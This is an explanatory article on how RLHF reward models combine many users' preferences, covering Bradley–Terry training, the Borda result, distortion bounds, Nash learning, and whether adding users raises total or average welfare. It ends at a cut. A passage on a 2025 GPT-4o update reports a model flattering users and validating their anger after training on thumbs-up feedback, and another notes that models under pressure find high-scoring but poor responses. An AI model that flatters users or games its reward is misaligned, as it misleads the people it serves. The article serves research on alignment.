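# Combining many users' preferences in one reward model, and whether adding users can make the total worse

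## How one reward model is trained on many users, and the question this raises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chat assistants, on people's judgments of what those systems produce. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, few people could define a helpful answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

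The people who make the choices have different preferences. One wants three lines and another wants three pages, and on a political question they may disagree about what a fair answer is. A single score has to represent all of them, so the method must combine their preferences. Researchers have begun to analyze this step with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to turn many preferences into one decision. A developer who sums or averages satisfaction over users must also ask how that figure changes when new users arrive, and whether a higher figure then means a better service.

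### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still revises, divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. By 2026, this is only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. Preference training mostly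 affects style, tone and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people to differ on these.

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors judged its responses. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Although it is convenient to speak of "users" comparing responses, here contractors did so in their place.

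To get from comparisons to scores, the developers need an assumption about how choices depend on quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write u(y) for the utility of response y to a user, a number that is larger when the response is better for that user. Then for two responses y and z to the same prompt,

P(user prefers y to z) = σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The difference u(y) − u(z) is how much better y is than z for this user. The factor β is choice sharpness. When β is near zero, the user chooses almost at random, and when β is very large, the user picks the better response almost every time, even if it is only slightly better.

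The reward model has the same form with one score r(y) in place of everyone's separate utilities. It needs no β of its own, because the scale of r absorbs it: P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)). A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scored response wins, and a gap of 3 to 95%. For each recorded comparison, training then applies the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

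The expression in brackets is the score of the response the person chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The function σ converts this difference into the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is close to zero when the probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the sum of these penalties. In this plain version, every comparison carries the same weight, so a user who contributes twice as many comparisons has roughly twice the influence.

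In the last step the language model is trained to maximise

average of r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model during training and π₀ is the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the responses that π generates. The second term is a charge for drifting away: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities over responses have moved apart, and λ sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues added the charge because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model under enough pressure will find responses that score well without being good.

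If training reached the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(y)/λ). When λ is 0.1, scoring 0.3 higher than a rival multiplies a response's odds against that rival by about 20. An error in combining preferences can therefore look minor in the reward model but become large in the finished system, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out.

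### Estimation and aggregation

Suppose 100 users compare y with z, and 60 choose y. The loss is smallest when r(y) − r(z) equals the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. At least two kinds of user group could produce this split. All 100 users could lean slightly towards y, each choosing it six times in ten, or 60 could always want y while 40 always want z. The fitted gap is the same in both cases because the counts are the same.

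In the first case the fit is an estimate of something the users share. In the second they share nothing that the score could be an estimate of, and 0.41 is better described as the result of a vote. Halpern and colleagues make this the centre of their survey: the usual reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth, and once the conflicts are real, reward modelling becomes preference aggregation. Others had noticed before them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, listed it among the method's unstated presumptions that one model can successfully represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, objected that an aggregation of this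 kind is implicit and hard to inspect. No engineer sits down and picks a voting rule; the choice of loss picks one. (In an idealised setting it ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.)

Some of the disagreement in real data is probably noise. The training contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. So a good part of the disagreement about summaries was probably due to haste or oversight, though colleagues can also persuade each other. Summaries also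 have something close to a right answer, unlike jokes or political questions.

The InstructGPT data could not show whether disagreements were mistakes or differences in taste. That requires at least two people's labels on the same pair, and to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues did split the contractors into five groups, train reward models on four groups at a time, and test them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups used in training. The small drop is some evidence that these contractors shared tastes. But OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the result does not support much confidence about the public at large. The InstructGPT team also warned that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree, for instance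 when a text mainly affects a minority group.

### Total, average and minimum

It is easier to judge whether an aggregate is good if we assume that utilities are known and can be compared between people, though both are large assumptions. Under them, the total rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, the average rule by the mean, and the minimum rule by the utility of the worst-off user or group.

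Halpern and colleagues give a small example where the choice of rule matters. One response is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The two have the same total and average, but the first ranks higher under the minimum rule. In practice, researchers often soften the minimum so that it does not depend on a single user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, uses the mean utility of the worst-off 30% of users and reports it beside the mean over all users.

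With n users, total welfare is n times average welfare, so as long as n stays the same, whatever raises one raises the other. Papers on reward models can therefore define "utilitarian welfare" as a mean, as both of these do, without changing which options rank higher.

The number of users, n, can change, as in three hypothetical outcomes for a service. A utility of zero means that a user is no better off than without the service. In outcome A, the service has 10 users and serves them very well. In A+, it serves the same 10 equally well and gives 990 others a very small benefit. In Z, it has 1,000 users, who each get slightly more than that small benefit.

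| Outcome | Users and utilities | Total | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 9 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| A+ | 10 at 9, 990 at 0.05 | 139.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Z | 1,000 at 0.2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Z has the highest total and A the lowest, while A has the highest average and Z's is far lower. Both rankings are hard to accept. Ranking by total puts a service that hardly anyone would miss above one that ten people value greatly. Ranking by average makes A+ much worse than A, because the average falls from 9 to 0.14, although nobody is worse off in A+ and 990 people are better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a claim of the same form about whole lives the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very good lives, there is a better, much larger one whose lives are barely worth living.

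The step from A+ to Z is different if both contain the same 1,000 people. Ten of them lose 8.8 each and 990 gain 0.15 each, a net gain of 60.5, and all three rules favour Z. Some people may think this is a bad trade, but that is an ordinary dispute about distribution within a fixed group. The rules disagree only when the number of users changes.

The position of zero also starts to matter there. Subtracting 0.2 from every utility in the table lowers A's total from 90 to 88 and Z's from 200 to 0, so A now ranks first by total as well. The order by average stays the same. Training a reward model doesn't determine where zero should be, because the loss depends only on differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. For InstructGPT, the researchers set the constant so that responses written by their contractors scored 0 on average. That convention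 is sensible for training, but it is unrelated to whether a user would be better off without the product.

### Which response, and which users

A reward model is built to identify which response is best for a given set of users. Which of two populations of different sizes a service treats better is a separate question. The model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. The number of people served is not an input, and every comparison the model learned from was between two responses to one prompt. Adding users to the training data can change which response scores highest, because their choices change the vote. But the score still rates only a response, so it doesn't show whether A or Z is the better outcome.

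People who run products face the second question when they choose between opening a service in a new country and spending the same money on existing customers. They can settle it through their choice of metric, without anyone having argued for the answer. The number of thumbs-up clicks behaves like a total and grows as users join, while the percentage of clicks that are thumbs-up behaves like an average and can fall if the new users are less enthusiastic.

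OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a launch decision that relied on such figures. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Before the launch, it had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The trial compared two versions of a model, so it was not a choice between A and Z, but the training behind the update did involve a decision about whose feedback counts. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, which left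 out people who never click. OpenAI believes that the changes, taken together, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Developers have had to decide whose feedback to collect since the method began. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, the customers who supplied prompts came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers used at most 200 prompts from any one customer, which limited the influence of heavy users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that developers cannot claim a model follows society's preferences if it was trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors. The obvious remedy is a better sample, and Conitzer and colleagues discuss several ways to get one,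 including methods for choosing citizens' assemblies and schemes in which people vote for representatives or delegate their say. All of these start from a stakeholder population, the people whom the system will affect. Who those people are depends partly on what the developer decides to build and for whom, which is still undecided in the choice between A and Z.

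## Theorems on what a pooled reward model computes

Theorists use a simplified case to work out which response scores highest in pooled training, where developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices. They assume one prompt, a finite list of responses, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. That ranking may or may not match the ranking by average utility, and theorems since 2023 have shown how much the two can differ.

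### The Borda theorem

The rule is the Borda count. The Borda score of y is the chance that a random user picks y over z, averaged over the alternatives z that users compare with y. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry training gives y a higher score than z exactly when y has the higher Borda score. The underlying identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on calculating tournament results, and Halpern and colleagues give a proof only a few lines long.

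With unlimited data, the training loss becomes

−(average over y and z of P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))).

At the minimum, no small change to any response's score can lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives, for every y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z) = Borda(y).

On the left is the win rate against a random opponent that the scores imply for y, and on the right is the rate at which y really wins. So the fit gets each response's overall win rate right, even where it gets particular pairs wrong. The left side is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it rises with r(y) because σ does. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r. (If one response won every comparison, its best score would be infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large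 scores, which keeps them finite without changing the order.)

If each user always picks the response with the higher utility, a second formula in the same paper gives the Borda score, which is the share of alternatives a response beats for each user, averaged over users. Pooled training thus replaces a response's utility to a user with its position in that user's ranking. Suppose one response out of a hundred would change a user's life and the other ninety-nine are nearly equal. The best response beats 99 others and the runner-up beats 98, so the two count almost the same.

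The authors checked this on artificial data in which each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was twice the number in half of all cases and zero in the other half, so the average utility was still the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from average utility. Response 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is 0.55, the same as that of response 0.45.

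The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. That may be a virtue on a political question, but for a joke or a poem the usual criticism is that it rewards blandness.

Because the score is a win rate against a random alternative, it also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, so A ranks first. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B and that 60% rank below A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and the paraphrase 100% of the time, so it averages 70%. B now ranks first, although no user has changed their mind. This is a realistic worry because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight when many others lie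 close to it, which requires a definition of "close".

As a routine step in preparing the data, many developers take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair and train only on the winner. The reward model then follows a different rule, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

### Slight preferences of many, large needs of few

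Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The service becomes slightly better for most users but much worse for low-income students, who rely on such advice to work out how to pay for college.

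The example doesn't specify utilities, so the ones here are assumed. Suppose 80% of users are high-income, a share the authors also use for illustration. These users get a utility of 0.50 from the grant information and 0.55 from the other content. The remaining 20% get 1 from the grant information and 0 from the other content. Average utility is then 0.60 with the grant information and 0.44 with the other content. If every user picks the option that is better for them, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by log 4, or 1.39.

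Less reliable choices would give a better result here. At a choice sharpness of β = 5, a high-income user picks the other content only 56% of the time, because a difference of 0.05 is hard to notice, while a low-income user picks the grant information 99% of the time. The grant information then wins 55% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. Above about β = 10, the grant information loses again. People who care little choose nearly at random, so their votes largely cancel out and the people who care a lot decide the result. As everyone's choices become more reliable, the data contain less information about how much each person cares.

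Under mild assumptions, pooled training ranks responses by average utility if individual users' deviations from each response's average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. The grant example violates this condition because the students whose utility is far above average for one response are far below average for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the learned ranking is wrong even though, for every pair of responses, most of the feedback favours the one with the higher average utility.

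A developer may still have reasons not to count every strong preference in full. The same paper warns that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It also points out that people may gain under the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences, and a method that gave stronger preferences more weight would give people a reason to exaggerate theirs.

### Identical choices, different average utility

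In general, no training procedure can recover average utility from the same data. The table shows two populations with β = 5, each consisting of a large group and a small group that makes up just under 20% of users.

| Population | Large group's utilities | Small group's utilities | Win rate of y | Average utility of y | Average utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | y 0, z 0.1 | y 1, z 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
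| Second | y 0.1, z 0 | y 0, z 1 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In the first population, members of the small group nearly always choose y and members of the large group choose z 62% of the time, so each response is chosen half the time overall. The second population is the same with y and z swapped. If each user makes one comparison, both populations produce the same data as fair coin flips would, however many users take part, even though y is the better response for one population and z for the other.

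The ambiguity arises because the curve that turns utility differences into choices is not a straight line. A utility difference of 0.1 moves the probability of choosing a response 12 percentage points away from one half. A difference of 1, ten times as large, moves it 49 points, only about four times as far, because the probability cannot go above 1. If the curve were a straight line, win rates would determine the average difference in utility exactly. Halpern and colleagues note that any other curve creates the ambiguity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a matching result for users who always pick the better response. They show that for any deterministic method a developer uses, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly.

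The minimum rule also fails. To avoid responses that leave some users very badly off, a developer needs to distinguish a population of indifferent users from one split between strong opposite preferences, but both populations can produce an even win rate. Halpern and colleagues report theorems by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues showing that one comparison per user cannot reveal which of two responses a more egalitarian objective favours. Both theorems hold even when utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses.

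Two comparisons per user can be enough to learn how preferences vary across users. If each person is asked the same question twice, indifferent people will give the same answer both times only half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always repeat their answer. More generally, correlations between each person's answers show what kinds of users there are and how common each kind is. Under mild structural conditions in the same linear setting, two comparisons per user identify this distribution completely, and a developer can then optimise for the total, the minimum or any other rule. Asking users to pick the best of three responses can also work, and the time someone takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is.

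Collecting two answers per person is easy, and InstructGPT's contractors each gave many. But pooled training does not record which answers came from the same person, so it cannot use the connection between them.

### Distortion: how much average utility can be lost

Some loss is therefore unavoidable when each user gives one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large it can be. Their measure is distortion: the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They put each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and suppose that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. They then prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

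(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. For scale, a user with β = 5 chooses the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time.

The proof uses a population much like the first one in the table. A small group gives one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and each of the others a small utility, say 0.1. With the right group sizes, each response in every pair wins half the comparisons. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, so a method choosing among a hundred responses can do no better than picking at random. It will nearly always pick a response with an average utility of 0.08, while the special response has 0.20, a ratio of about 2.5. If the large group's utility shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, the ratio approaches the value in the formula.

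If each user gives two or more comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response by looking at which answers the same user tends to give together. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. Many respected voting rules, including Borda, have this property.

RLHF does worse than the limit. If the trained model may move any distance from the starting model, it always gives the response with the highest Borda score. The distortion is then at most the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, it is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount.

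The loss can be much larger when a KL limit keeps the trained model close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c. Their utilities are 1/β, 0 and 1 for most users, and 0, 1 and 0 for a tiny minority. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. In effect, the trained model can only choose between a and b. The reward model has little data from direct comparisons of a and b, so their scores mostly reflect how often each beats c. Both usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of the minority's votes. So b gets the higher score, and training moves almost all the probability to it.

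The distortion grows exponentially with β. At β = 5, with c about 150 times as common in the comparisons as either of the others, a 3% minority is enough to put b ahead of a. Average utility is then about a sixth of what a would have given, even though a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons. At β = 10, with c about 22,000 times as common, one user in 4,000 is enough, and average utility is a four-hundredth of what it could have been. If the developer picks the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion can have no upper limit.

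### The reply: matching the comparisons to the starting model

The three-response example needs a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, a team that again included Haghtalab, took up the question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF.

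*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* keeps the Bradley–Terry model of users and covers several strengths of the KL penalty. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts scores off at a fixed limit so that no response gets an extreme score. The result depends on B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. If no response is more than a hundred times as common in one as in the other, B is about 4.6. In a regime the paper calls representative, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When the comparisons come from the starting model itself, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

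This is good news for a developer who asks people to compare responses sampled from the starting model, but less so for one who reuses old comparisons of another model's output. Even the best possible distortion still grows with β. At β = 5, a method that meets the limit exactly could deliver only 40% of the attainable average utility to some population, and a constant factor on top of that could matter a good deal.

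All these figures are also worst cases, and they depend on where zero utility is set. Distortion is a ratio, so adding the same amount to every utility brings it closer to 1. Suppose that in the population behind the limit, even the worst response is worth 0.5 to everyone, all differences in utility are half as large, and users are twice as sensitive to them. Users then make the same choices as before, but the two averages become 0.60 and 0.54, a ratio of 1.11 instead of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues need nonnegative utilities for the ratio to make sense, but comparisons do not determine where zero is.

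### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, attains the limit without giving each response a single score.

Scores cannot represent a cycle in majority preferences. For example, one third of users might rank a above b above c, another third b above c above a, and the rest c above a above b. Every user is consistent, yet two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. A reward model gives all three responses the same score, so the scores don't show the strong majority on each pair.

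Nash learning begins by fitting a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that a user prefers the first to the second. The developer then looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted language model. This is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each submit a response and try to have theirs preferred. In the example with the cycle, the solution is to give a, b and c one third of the time each. If one response beats every other by majority, the solution is to give that response every time. Nobody can calculate the equilibrium directly for a large language model, so developers approach it through self-play, in which the model trains against versions of itself.

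The proof that this meets the limit is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

L is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope from 0 to β. Let u be a user's utility for a response from the Nash-trained model, and v the same user's utility for a response from the permitted model with the highest average utility. The Nash-trained model wins at least half the time, so the average of the left side over users and responses is at least zero. The average of the right side must then be at least zero too, which gives

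L · (average utility of the Nash-trained model) ≥ ℓ · (best attainable average utility).

The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, the formula for the limit. The argument works for any starting model, KL limit and mix of comparisons. The bound for the Borda rule contains a square because its proof has to compare the winner with the best response through all their opponents, which takes two steps of this kind.

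However, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Nash training is harder than RLHF, because the developer has to solve a min-max problem, finding the best model against the best opponent, instead of a simpler one-sided optimisation. The paper also cites a test on summaries in which a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF-trained one.

Nash learning would also have dropped the grant information above β = 10, just as RLHF does, because with only two responses the equilibrium is to give whichever one the majority chooses. This is consistent with the theorem, since a guarantee of "within a factor of 5" allows a fall from 0.60 to 0.44. When users always pick the better response, β is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

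The guarantee also covers only the average over everyone, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that subgroups may do much worse. For services that know something about their users, such as their settings or custom instructions, they propose a method that gives different groups different mixtures of responses. It meets the same limit for every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap. The result is stronger for a group whose members share a favourite response. If the trained model is allowed to always give that response, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulates, whatever β is. In the college example, a chatbot that knew which students had low incomes could give the grant information to them alone. But if group membership doesn't help predict what people prefer, the old limit still holds.

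### When the reward model cannot give every response its own score

The results so far assume that each response can have its own score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it bases scores on features that responses share. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that such a model may score z higher than y even if every user prefers y to z.

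In an extreme case, the only feature is length, and the score is a number θ times the length. Three responses have lengths 10, 2 and 1, and everyone likes the longest best and the shortest second best, perhaps because the middle one contains a mistake. A positive θ gets both comparisons with the longest response right and the other one wrong, while a negative θ does the reverse. The loss is smallest at a θ of about 0.4, so the middle response scores higher than the shortest, even though everyone prefers the shortest. This happens although all the users agree, and a reward model that could give each response any score would get all three comparisons right.

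The theorem applies to reward models that are linear in a fixed list of features and to a broad family of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer kinds of model. Developers often train the features along with the rest of the reward model, which lets it fit people's preferences more closely. The theorem shows that these reversals are possible, but not how often they happen, and a large network with good features may rarely produce one. Still, it means that real reward models only approximate the ideal that the Borda theorem describes, and that they can fail a test that every standard voting rule passes.

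### Averaging personal models instead of pooling

A developer who records who made each choice can instead fit a separate reward model for each user and average the scores. Gölz and colleagues note that, with many comparisons from one person, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers that person's utilities up to an added constant. If everyone has the same β, the averaged scores then rank responses by average utility. In the college example, the grant information would come first at any finite β, because the average utilities of 0.60 and 0.44 do not depend on how reliably people choose.

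Few services have enough data to train a separate model for each user, and Halpern and colleagues regard doing so as infeasible when each user gives only a few comparisons. Methods for personalising language models instead estimate a few numbers for each user from a handful of choices and share the rest of the model between users.

The fit recovers each person's utility multiplied by that person's β, so someone who chooses twice as reliably as another person with the same utilities has twice the influence on the average. For someone who never makes a mistake, the fitted differences grow without limit. The developer therefore has to rescale the personal scores, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1, and this amounts to deciding how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

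Even with perfect personal scores on a common scale, a minority can have less than its proportional share of influence on the language model's output. Suppose that 80% of the personal models score z higher than y by 1, and 20% score y higher by 1. The average favours z by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the minority has exactly a fifth of the weight in that average. The language model is then trained on the averaged score. If it starts out giving y and z equally often and the KL penalty λ is 0.1, the odds in favour of z become e^6, or about 400 to 1, so the minority's preferred response appears about 0.25% of the time. A high KL penalty would prevent this. At λ = 1, y would still appear 35% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call the general tendency preference collapse, in which optimisation concentrates on a few high-scoring responses and amplifies majority views.

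To avoid it, the developer can keep the personal models separate and pick one at random each time the system responds. The minority's response then appears about 20% of the time. But if each user gets a utility of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other, picking at random gives an average utility of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for always giving z. A system that uses the same mixture for everyone can give the minority its share only by lowering the average.

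## What adding users does to the total and to the average

The results so far compare ways to serve one fixed group of users. When the group grows, the total also depends on which level of utility counts as zero, and comparisons between responses cannot determine that level.

### Where zero lies

Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter in Bradley–Terry training, so a developer can add any constant to every score. With a fixed number of users, this changes every option's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same. But if one service has 10 users and another has 1,000, it changes the first total by 10 times the constant and the second by 1,000 times the constant.

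Subtracting a small constant from every score can reverse the ranking of the totals for outcomes A and Z, the services with 10 and 1,000 users. Subtracting 0.15 lowers A's total from 90 to 88.5 and Z's from 200 to 50. The ranking reverses when the constant exceeds about 0.11.

The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare two responses to the same prompt and anything added to both scores cancels out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related result, that two sets of scores express the same preferences over language models exactly when they differ by one positive scale factor and a separate constant for each prompt. This is a problem when new users bring new prompts. If responses to a pupil's question about fractions score around 2 and responses to a tenant's question about a lease score around 5, we can't conclude from the comparisons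 that the tenant is better served. A reward model's shared parameters do link the two constants, but only as a by-product of how the network generalises.

Statisticians choose the constant by convention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) advises either imposing a normalisation or reading the scores only as comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. A score of zero then means that an item is as good as the average item on the list, even if every item on the list is useless.

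*UtilityBench* (2026), which weighs a language model's errors by their consequences, also has to choose a unit. It subtracts the median from the fitted scores, exponentiates the result and multiplies by 2. This makes the penalty for a wrong answer 2 on the median item, with penalties ranging from 0.07 to 104.7 across items, while a right answer earns 1. The comparisons determine the ratios between the penalties, but the 2 is a modelling choice.

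*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses another convention, measuring a person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two options on offer. This works well for comparing models that serve the same people. But if the options are worth −9 and −10 to someone, a system that always picks the first gives that person a welfare of +0.5, even though they would have been better off with neither. When welfare is summed, adding such people raises the total.

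### Asking people how much a response is worth

Cardinal feedback records how much better one response is than another, while an ordinary comparison records only which is better. Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback on more than 25,000 pairs of responses by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They wanted to capture trade-offs between prompts. Correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake may both win nearly every comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model would then rate them as equally valuable. Whitfill and Slocum trained on the bids by least squares, so that the difference between two responses' scores matches the price people put on it.

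In a first test, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on bids selected a labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. The gain was smaller in a full training run. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but weighting each case by its bid gave training on bids a lead of 56.7% to 52.8%. Training on bids did worse where the responses differed only in style. Although nobody had to pay what they bid, the bids seem to carry some information about importance.

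These bids provide a unit for measuring preferences but no zero point, because a bid to move from one response to another measures a difference, and any constant added to both responses' scores cancels out. The same is true of *ResponseRank* (2025), which infers the strength of a preference from signals such as response time. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets labelers spread probability over the candidate answers to show how much they like each one. Those probabilities add up to 1 whether the answers are all excellent or all bad.

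The bottom of a rating scale is different from the zero point. Someone may rate a response 20 out of 100 and still be glad to have it. A scale could supply a zero by marking the point at which the user would be equally happy with or without the service, but people would still use the scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling such ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person, and Park and colleagues note that users may give extreme ratings to gain influence.

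A more direct method is to ask people what they would pay to have the service at all. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models and then state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. A bid of zero means that the person values having the subscription no more than not having it. But the bids were hypothetical, and they cannot show harm, because a person whom the service would harm and a person who has no use for it would both bid $0. A total of such bids can therefore never fall when people join, even if the service harms them.

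Economists use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to get honest bids. A participant names the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at that price. The bid doesn't affect the price, so a participant gains nothing by overstating or understating. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants used money from the researchers to bid this way for the chance to use an AI tool on a task and earn $0.50 if they succeeded. Their bids therefore mostly reflect how likely they thought the tool was to earn them the $0.50. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used the procedure for AI-written texts, with bids of up to $15, but did not carry out the payments.

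Even real payments would leave two problems. The value of not having a service depends on what else is available, so bids fall when a free competitor appears, even if the service hasn't changed. And a dollar means more to a poor user than to a rich one, so a sum of bids gives the rich more weight. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's bids by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how freely people spend, but also any real differences in how much they care. They can ignore that loss because their target is the developer's own preference, not the sum of different people's welfare.

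### When the best attainable total cannot fall

Suppose the zero point of utility is known and utilities can be compared between people. Then adding users cannot lower the best attainable total if the service can keep behaving as it did before they joined and that behavior gives the new users a combined utility of at least zero.

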